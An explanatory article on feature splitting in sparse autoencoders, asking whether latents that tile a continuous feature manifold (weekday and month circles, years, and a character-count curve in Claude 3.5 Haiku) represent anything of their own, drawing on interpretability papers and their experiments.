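# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: do the latents that cover a continuous manifold have content of their own?

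## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long learned list. Feature splitting occurs when researchers lengthen the list and several narrower parts take the place of one. Sometimes the narrower parts correspond to different kinds of thing, and sometimes they cover neighbouring stretches of a single scale, such as temperature or the length of a line of text. In the second case, it is unclear whether the larger network represents each stretch or the autoencoder has cut one continuous representation into pieces. The problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its inner workings.

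### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation is a vector, which means it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and most neurons do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

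The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. A feature is, roughly, a property or variable that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as

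x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where x is the activation, wᵢ the direction of feature i and aᵢ its value. The familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activation is linear. Nobody has a settled definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three, and worked with the idea of a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, while warning against early attachment to any definition.

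The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference can be tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

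A linear map cannot fully recover such features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each. A readout that includes a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and keeps positive ones, recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough. If one feature makes the shared number positive, the other makes it negative, and the two rarely occur together, the sign usually shows which is present.

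### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. A latent is active when its entry is above zero, and it then adds its column of D, called the decoder direction, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The reconstruction has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. This similarity is why researchers hope that latents correspond to features, but it does not establish that they do. Shi and colleagues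 therefore distinguish latents from features, but many papers, including some of the most influential, call the latents "features".

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activity of all N latents multiplied by a constant λ. The formula assumes that each decoder direction has length one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activity in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

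*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how the two loss terms trade off in a simplified case, where a feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Without a latent for the feature, the autoencoder incurs a loss of 1 each time the feature occurs. With one latent, it reconstructs the feature exactly and incurs only the penalty λ. The latent therefore lowers the loss as long as λ is below 1, and a second latent for the same feature would not lower it further.

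The researcher chooses the layer to study, the text to run through the model, the dictionary size N and the strength of the sparsity penalty, λ. In designs that drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each input, the researcher chooses k instead of λ. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents and λ set to 5. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

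Training determines where each decoder direction points, which inputs activate each latent, and how many latents cover any one subject. No one supplies a list of the network's features, or even their number. Researchers choose N, the number of latents, so a dictionary of four million latents is not evidence that the network has four million features.

### The discovery of feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported feature splitting in October 2023. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, from 512 latents to 131,072, on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, and noticed that latents came in clusters that grew with the dictionary. One example was base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

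Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one activated more on letters and another more on digits. The team could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text. The latent for digits also did less to raise the probability of another digit coming next, because the model's tokenizer would already have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Here the larger dictionary exposed distinctions that nobody had looked for, and at least one of them affected the model's output.

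Bricken and colleagues conjectured from such cases that there is an ideal set of "true features", many of them tightly clustered, and that a small dictionary merges each cluster into one latent while a larger dictionary separates it. Choosing the wrong dictionary size would then be fairly harmless, since it would only change the level of detail. But they also suggested that some features might be "feature manifolds", continuous objects of more than one dimension, and that some of these would have no unique description as a finite set of directions. They noted in a parenthesis that this might explain why splitting continued as dictionaries grew, and added that the "correct number of features" might then be ill-posed.

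The following year, Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in a full-sized model, where one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Neither report shows that splitting always uncovers finer structure, and splitting can lower the loss even when there is none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two round clouds of points, which gave a dictionary exactly two things to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The appearance of new latents is therefore weak evidence of new features.

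### Splitting kinds and splitting ranges

A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for beagles, poodles and terriers. The larger dictionary has split a general kind into more specific ones. *A is for Absorption*, a paper on the failures of splitting, uses the example of a latent for mathematics that divides into algebra and geometry. Such splits can go wrong in various ways, but they have a plausible standard of correctness. Beagles differ from poodles whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder, and splitting can naturally stop once every breed the network distinguishes has a latent.

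Lengths, dates and temperatures have no such stopping place. There is no natural gap between 15 and 20 degrees, and a dictionary that divides the temperature scale into ten stretches could as well have divided it into twelve. In a simple model by Michaud and colleagues, where every feature is either present or absent, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features, so a larger dictionary reaches rarer features. By contrast, when they trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, each latent was active on its own arc. The loss fell slowly as the arcs became finer, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not divide the shape into ever finer pieces, and Michaud and colleagues leave open which geometry is typical of real networks. The distinction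 between separate items and continuous ranges can also be unclear, since some language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle.

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which position encodes the value of a variable. A manifold for temperature, for example, is like a bent wire hung in a room, with temperatures marked along it from freezing to boiling. The room is activation space, and the network represents 20 degrees by placing its activation at the 20-degree mark. Similar temperatures lie close together on the wire. If the wire were straight and ran outward from the origin, one latent could cover all of it, and the latent's activity would give the temperature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat the single direction of the linear representation hypothesis as this special case. In general,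 they describe an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold in use. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already revised the superposition hypothesis in a similar way, allowing a feature to occupy several dimensions.

A single direction from the origin cannot follow a curve, but an autoencoder can cover the curve with several latents. Each latent's direction points at a different stretch of the curve, and the latent is active only near that stretch. This is called tiling, and the range of values on which a latent is active is its receptive field. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from a language model's temperature curve. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and a latent labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments"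 is active at the other. Goodfire compares such latents to the blind men in the proverb, who each touch one part of an elephant and come away with a different idea of the animal.

Real dictionaries are messier than this picture. An autoencoder could in principle use a small fixed group of latents as coordinate axes for the whole curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, they mostly found a mixture they call dilution, in which many latents overlap, some narrow and some broad, and no compact group accounts for the curve. They also point out that different tilings can describe one curve equally well, so two training runs may divide it differently without either being wrong. They concede that "manifold" is partly a hopeful name for what look like curved, low-dimensional structures. Still, the curves appear to affect the model's answers,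 which changed smoothly on questions about things like temperature when the team moved activations along them.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a network represents temperature on a curve, and one latent is active roughly between 15 and 20 degrees. What, if anything, does that latent represent? Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and took no side. The question about the latent is narrower and arises even if we fully accept that the network represents temperature.

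One answer is that the latent has its own content. It represents mild temperatures, much as a latent for beagles represents beagles, so ten such latents on the curve are ten features. This view fits the common practice of labeling every latent, and it is most convincing where some later part of the network responds specifically to that stretch. Its weakness is that the number of features can depend on the dictionary size. If a researcher trains a second autoencoder with twice as many latents, the stretch from 15 to 20 degrees may split in two, although the network has not changed.

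Alternatively, only the whole curve has content. On this view, the network has a single representation, of temperature, and the activation's position on the curve gives the value. The latent marks off part of the curve as a grid square marks off part of a map, and its borders reflect how someone drew the grid. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why narrow latents can be such good detectors, and has to account for any case where the network treats one stretch of the curve differently from its neighbours.

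Alternatively, both descriptions may be correct and differ only in their usefulness. An activation at the 17-degree mark lies at a definite point on the temperature curve and also within the interval from 15 to 20. Someone who wants an alarm for freezing weather may need only the latent at the cold end, while someone who wants to know how the network compares two temperatures will need the curve. This attractive answer explains little unless its defenders can say what makes a description in terms of intervals correct. The interval from 15.3 to 18.9 degrees also contains the activation, and no one supposes that the network represents that interval separately.

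## One continuous feature or many separate ones: weekdays and months

Weekdays are a useful test case because they are seven separate items with their own names and also stretches of continuous time. A latent for Tuesday may therefore correspond to its own feature, or it may cover one part of a circular, two-dimensional feature. To decide, we need a criterion for whether a set of activations belongs to one multidimensional feature or to several one-dimensional features that happen to occur together.

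### Rays, and midnight on Tuesday

Chris Olah discussed such a criterion in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He first separated two claims that earlier statements of the linear representation hypothesis had combined. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which means that the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors (composition as addition), and that a feature's vector grows longer without changing direction as the feature becomes stronger (intensity as scaling). Olah considered the second claim much deeper, and a circle of values can satisfy it as well as a single direction can.

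Scaling limits the shapes such a feature can take. Suppose a network represents Tuesday as a point on a circle around the origin. If Tuesday is more strongly present in a text, the activation should lie further out in the same direction, and if it is barely present, near the origin. Each point on the circle therefore belongs to a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin, and only a change of angle can turn Tuesday into Wednesday. Addition is less restrictive, because adding other features hardly changes the represented day if their directions are almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

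Each ray has a fixed meaning, so Olah compared a multidimensional feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. This explains why a researcher who looks only for Tuesday can find it with a single direction. But there is no more reason to call the ray for noon on Tuesday a feature than the ray for ten past twelve, so anyone who counts rays as features must count infinitely many. A latent that covers part of a circle has a decoder direction along one of these rays. Activations in that direction mean something, but a neighbouring ray would have served as well.

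Olah thought that any multidimensional feature could probably also be described as a set of one-dimensional features that act as coordinates. Continuity would favour the multidimensional description. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the representation is continuous. If only seven rays are ever useful, then those seven are privileged, and seven features in a ring would be a fair description. Olah was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

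### A statistical definition

Olah's note responded to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT. Their definition of a reducible feature has the advantage that a computer can apply it without anyone having to interpret the activations. The paper treats a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the list into two shorter lists, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

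The first condition is that the feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Latitude and longitude are the example. Every place has both, but if the two vary independently, they are two features that occur together and not one feature with two dimensions. The second condition is that the feature is a mixture. In that case, a fraction w of the inputs lies in a lower-dimensional slice where b is zero, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere:

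p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b)

Here q and r are the distributions of the two groups, and δ(b) places all its probability at b = 0. Dog breeds are an example, assuming each breed has its own axis and only one breed is present at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation of the axes makes it meet either condition, and only irreducible features count as truly multidimensional.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the team turned each into a score. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, at the rotation that makes this number smallest. A low score means that some choice of axes makes a and b nearly independent. The ε-mixture index is

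M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

To compute the score, an optimiser searches for the thin band that contains the largest share of the points. The vector v sets the band's direction, c sets its position, and ε, which was 0.1 for the weekdays, sets its width. A high score suggests a mixture.

For the weekday points in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the separability index was 0.9506 bits and the mixture index was 0.4750. An artificial feature built to be irreducible scored 2.683 and 0.1784, and a reducible one scored 0.3691 and 0.6396. The weekdays fall between the two on both indices, and almost half of their points lie within one thin band. Bunching may partly explain this. If the points formed seven tight bunches of equal size at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through any two corners would contain two-sevenths of them (29%).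 Read strictly, the formula would classify this heptagon as a mixture even if its corners followed the order of the week perfectly.

The scores are more informative as a ranking. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. Combining the scores differently moved months to 105th. They acknowledge that their definition of reducibility is purely statistical, involves no intervention on the network, and in practice gives a degree of reducibility that may be subjective.

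### How clustering exposed the circles

The team found the groups using existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and new ones, with 65,536 latents each, that they trained on three layers of Mistral 7B. They reasoned that two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary should instead tile the circle with many latents. Neighbouring latents would have similar decoder directions, so an algorithm that groups similar directions should put all the circle's latents together.

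For each group, the team rebuilt the activations using only the latents in that group. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the points along pairs of these directions. The days and months appeared in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked intensity and corresponded to the radius, so the full shape resembled a cone. This fits Olah's account, in which a circular feature that varies in strength is a bundle of rays from the origin.

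Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by using the autoencoder to find the right plane. It made no difference which latent covered which arc, and different autoencoder designs divide the weekday circle differently. Engels and colleagues therefore question whether single latents are suitable units for explaining what a model computes. They also found few other interpretable shapes and could not say why. Multidimensional features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may have missed them.

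### Whether the models use the circles

To test whether the circles seen in plots affect a model's answers, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 problems like "two days from Monday" and 144 like "four months from January", covering every starting point and every delay of up to one full cycle. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, where random guessing would give about 7 and 12. GPT-2 still has clear circles for both weekdays and months, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

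The team intervened on the activations of the two larger models. They first fitted a circular probe, a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activation to a position on a circle, with each day at its own angle. At the token for the starting day, they then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the problems. Without this averaging, the model might recover the original day from a second copy of the information.

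In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The effect disappeared at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token. The plane that the team had found by clustering latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using it put the new answer's logit above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When the team applied both planes to layer 6 without refitting, the difference was 2.32 for the autoencoder's plane, while the probe no longer had any useful effect. The plane found from the latents is therefore one that the model relies on across several layers.

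The team also moved the activation to points that no ordinary prompt produces. They tried 100 angles, at distances from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded which day Mistral 7B ranked highest at each point. They concluded that the angle encodes the starting day. This is consistent with the idea that scaling a feature changes its intensity, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a continuous circle or seven separate directions. The plane would divide into regions in either case, because the model had only seven answers to choose from.

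### What lies between two days

Engels and colleagues report that in ordinary text, the weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the month activations at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with empty space between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B could produce activations in these gaps, they gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the results in the same plane as the plain weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

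Mistral 7B thus roughly passes Olah's test, but the test is weak. The activations came from layer 30 of 32, well after the layers where moving the day around the circle changed the answer, and the team did not check whether the model uses the intermediate positions. Seven separate features could also produce these positions. A phrase about late Tuesday might activate a Tuesday feature strongly and a Wednesday feature weakly, and the sum of their vectors would lie between the two days. The midpoint between neighbouring corners of a regular heptagon is at 90% of the full radius, so a blend of two days would be hard to distinguish from a point on the circle. If the radius encodes intensity, a radius 10% shorter would not be evidence of blending either, because it could reflect lower intensity.

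Researchers have continued to argue about this gap. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) announces in its title a rival to the continuous circle. It uses a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through the average activation for each of the seven days. In every model fit, the shortest closed route through the seven averages followed the calendar. To steer the model from day s to position u on the curve, one adds the difference between the two points to the activation a:

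x = a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the chosen point on the curve and c is the average for day s. When u is one of the seven days, this simply replaces one day's average with another's. Between the days, σ(u) depends on how the researcher chose to join the averages. One can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so the curve itself is no evidence of continuity, and everything depends on how the model responds to the positions in between.

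*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances in a model's activation space with distances between its output distributions. For example, a model that answers Friday might be expected to give most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. For both weekdays and months, distances along the curve in activation space approximately matched the distances between output distributions, and straight-line distances matched them less well. This supports the view that the model represents the order of the days, since seven unrelated features would not explain the match. It does not show that the feature is continuous, because seven points can have an order and distances without any values between them.

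### Llama converts months into numbers

According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. A model that represents months on a circle could instead turn half a circle from August to February. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do compute with circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) expected that Llama might do the same with months, but found that it does not.

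The model has a circle of months at the token that names the starting month, but it combines the month with the delay at the last token of the question, in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. To identify what layer 18 computes, they located a small subspace of the activation that contains the result and copied its contents from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions without the intervention. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such transfers from months to addition, over 60% gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and none gave a month.

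The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both sums lead to September. The two numbers would share a point on a circle of twelve months, so the representation cannot be such a circle. It consists instead of circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. The circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit. About 0.2% of the layer's neurons, 28 in total, perform most of the addition, and the same neurons serve ordinary addition, weekdays, months and hours. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%.

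The errors support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum went past December. If the model were rotating around a circle, every starting month would be equally easy, so January must have a special status as month number one. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) extended the month questions to sums as high as 96, and accuracy fell to 36.3% overall. Fine-tuning the model on these questions made its decimal circles sharper.

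Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the decimal circles to ten times their normal size to steer the answer by moving the sum around them, which suggests that they had not found everything the model uses. They did not work out how the model converts the sum back into a month. They also studied only one model and only addition problems, so Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B may work differently.

Even so, the result changes what we can conclude from the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In their experiments, moving the starting month around the circle changed the answer, but this would also happen if a later layer only read the month's number from the circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months seems to provide the input, while the addition takes place in a different representation.

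A model needs only twelve distinguishable positions to read off a month's number, so a latent for August could match a distinction the model uses, while a latent for the stretch between August and September would match nothing in this task. But later parts of a network don't have to divide a circle into arcs. One of the 28 neurons has an input that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 10:00 or 15:00, and no single arc of the clock contains only those hours.

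### Near-discrete positions in a 3D model

Weekdays are already discrete, so their bunching may only reflect the calendar. Position in space is continuous, which makes a result from a model of 3D objects more surprising. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses 3D shapes and rebuilds them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on vectors that each correspond to a point on an object. Three continuous coordinates would be enough to give a point's position, but most latents were active in stripes along one axis and were either on or off within a region.

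Miao and colleagues conclude that the network itself represents position as a set of nearly discrete states. The stripes alone do not support this, because Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a continuous circle, and the autoencoders divided it in a similar way.

The stronger evidence comes from 848,000 experiments on about 53,000 objects, in which the team gradually removed one latent's contribution and measured the error in the rebuilt shape. The error typically stayed low at first, rose quickly over a short interval and then levelled off. The rise was sharpest for the latents whose removal did the most damage. In the images, parts of an object faded out in one place and appeared in another, rather than sliding across the space between.

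These steps show that the second half of the network, which rebuilds the shape, responds abruptly to the removal of a latent, but not that it responds abruptly to a change of position. Fading out one latent pushes the activation off the curve of normal positions, whereas a test of continuity would move it along the curve from one position to the next. A network that classifies each point in space as inside or outside an object might well have thresholds even if its positions were continuous.

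Miao and colleagues also trained ten autoencoders of each size on different parts of the data and compared the resulting dictionaries. The average similarity fell from 0.42 with 256 latents to 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. This fits poorly with a fixed set of positional states, because one might expect larger dictionaries to agree on those states. They suspect the cause is the large number of possible tilings, which is also what one would expect from a continuous axis.

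### Is the distinction well formed?

Bricken and colleagues raised two possibilities that a list of project ideas from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presents as rival explanations of feature splitting. Either there is one mostly continuous feature, which dictionaries divide at different resolutions, or there are a finite number of similar features, which a small dictionary groups together. One could object that these are the same explanation, because every feature is both ultimately discrete, since computers store activations with limited precision, and approximately continuous, since the network would behave almost identically with exact real numbers.

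No experiment on a neural network can establish continuity in the strict mathematical sense, as the objection says, but neither explanation requires it. A representation with small enough steps is nearly continuous, and the size of the steps can be measured. The relevant question is whether they are much larger than those that numerical precision imposes.

The two explanations lead to different predictions at that scale. If there are seven separate weekday features, ordinary activations should form seven clusters with gaps between them, phrases about times between days should have no consistent position, and the model's behaviour should change suddenly at some point as an activation is moved from one day to the next. A larger dictionary should also gain no more useful divisions once it has a latent for each day. If there is one continuous feature, intermediate inputs should have intermediate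 positions, moving an activation gradually should change the model's behaviour gradually, and larger dictionaries should divide the feature more finely for as long as the extra latents lower the loss.

The evidence on weekdays is mixed. The ordinary activations are discrete, but the phrases about early and late times behave as we would expect if the feature were continuous. The two explanations are therefore distinct, but a single representation can partly fit each. They are harder to tell apart when the separate items are numerous and close together. A model might represent the 365 dates of a year as 365 neighbouring points or as positions on a loop, and if the points are close enough, its behaviour may give no reason to prefer either description.

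### Distance along the curve

A single definition of a feature can also cover both cases. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. The set may contain one value, seven or a continuum. They then assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction varies continuously with the value. The representation therefore has the same basic form as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

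This says nothing yet about how far apart the points are. For that, Modell and colleagues add a second assumption, that for nearby values z and z′ the cosine similarity between their directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

Here φ(z) is the vector of length one that represents z, and g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos, which for small d is approximately −2g′(0)d². A small step in value therefore produces a step in activation space that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. When one adds up the small steps along a path, the same factor applies to its whole length:

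length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the space of values

Distance along the curve is then proportional to distance between values, even if the curve bends so much that straight-line distances are misleading.

The team tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years lay in almost perfect order along a curve, but the distances did not match the calendar because recent years were further apart. The distances matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99, when the team replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, dates of the year fitted an ordinary yearly cycle with a correlation of 0.97. For weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, Modell and colleagues looked at the circles of Engels and colleagues in three dimensions and saw loops that also bend up and down. The loops look like neat circles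 partly because a two-dimensional view hides these bends. The extra bends may be useful, since a curve that passes through more dimensions lets a later layer compute more functions of the value in a single linear step.

Modell and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity penalty leads an autoencoder to place its decoder directions along such curves, and that this causes much of the observed feature splitting. They did not test the conjecture. On the logarithmic scale in their result for years, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. If the conjecture holds, an autoencoder that divided this curve into pieces of equal length would have some latents that cover a few recent years and others that cover decades. Researchers could not tell from the latents' labels that the pieces are equally long in the network's representation.

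## A worked case: ten latents and one curve for character count

Weekdays are few and have names, which makes it hard to tell whether a model represents them as a continuous circle or as seven separate points. The number of characters since the last line break takes many more values, and neighbouring values matter in almost the same way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count. It identifies both a family of latents and a curve that represent the count, and traces how later parts of the model use it, so the two descriptions can be compared at every step.

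### The line-breaking task

Old emails, source code and judicial rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits on the line. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, without character counts, so it has to add up the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

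The main example is a passage about choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word would take the line to 52 characters, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, "tin" fits and Haiku writes it.

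The team made test texts by removing the line breaks from varied prose and inserting new ones at word boundaries, with maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Four descriptions of a count of 42

The latents came from a crosscoder with a dictionary of 10 million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one layer, while a crosscoder uses the same latents to reconstruct the activations at several. In the version used for Haiku, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the activations at that layer and the later ones.

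Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activity at every character count and found ten latents whose activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each is active over one range of counts, and two or three are active at a time. At the word "called", 42 characters into the line, two of the active latents had ranges of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Since 42 is just outside the second range, these borders are only approximate. In this description, a count of 42 is a pattern of activity across the ten latents, with most at or near zero.

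Ten latents can distinguish many more than ten counts because their activity is graded. As the line grows, one latent's activity falls while the next one's rises, and the reconstruction moves from the first decoder direction towards the second. Suppose that the two directions, d₁ and d₂, were perpendicular and had activities cos t and sin t. The reconstruction

x̂ = cos(t) d₁ + sin(t) d₂

would then follow a quarter of a circle as t went from 0 to 90 degrees. The real activities rise and fall in roughly this way. When the team rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, the averages closely followed the original ones, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

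The count can also be described without any latents. The team averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, so a count of 42 can be written as six coordinates, and tokens with similar counts have similar coordinates. The 95% covers only variance among the averages, and individual activations also vary for many reasons unrelated to the count.

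In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. A count of 42 is a position on this one-dimensional curve. To read a token's count, one projects its activation onto the subspace and finds the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projection as the model's confidence in the count, which matches Olah's idea of intensity as scaling.

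For the last description, the team trained 150 probes, one for each character count, to classify activations. For each token, the probes assign a probability to every count from 1 to 150. After layer 1, their estimates had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, so a count of 42 is hard to tell from 45 at this stage. The team attributes this error to noise in the representation itself, which would also explain the latents' wide ranges. The probes' responses become sharper over the next layers.

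A much simpler probe, which returns the count as a single number, also works well, accounting for 98.5% of the variance in the count after layer 1. Such a probe needs only one axis along which the curve advances steadily, and the curve need not be straight, just as height tracks a person's progress up a spiral staircase. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

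### Why the curve bends and ripples

Neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish if their vectors lay along a straight line. Suppose the vector for count n had length nδ, where δ is the smallest gap that can be detected despite noise. The vector for 150 would then be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A language model also rescales its activations between steps, which removes much of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and differ in direction.

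The opposite solution would be to give every count its own perpendicular direction. This would use 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 120. A better arrangement would make the vectors for nearby counts similar and those for distant counts perpendicular. This is easy in 150 dimensions but not in six, and compressing the arrangement into six produces the ripples.

To show why, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the range of counts with a circle, so that they could ignore its ends. On a circle, the desired pattern of similarity is a narrow peak surrounded by zeros. Any such pattern is a sum of cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the largest waves. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two frequencies. If all five components have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

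s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

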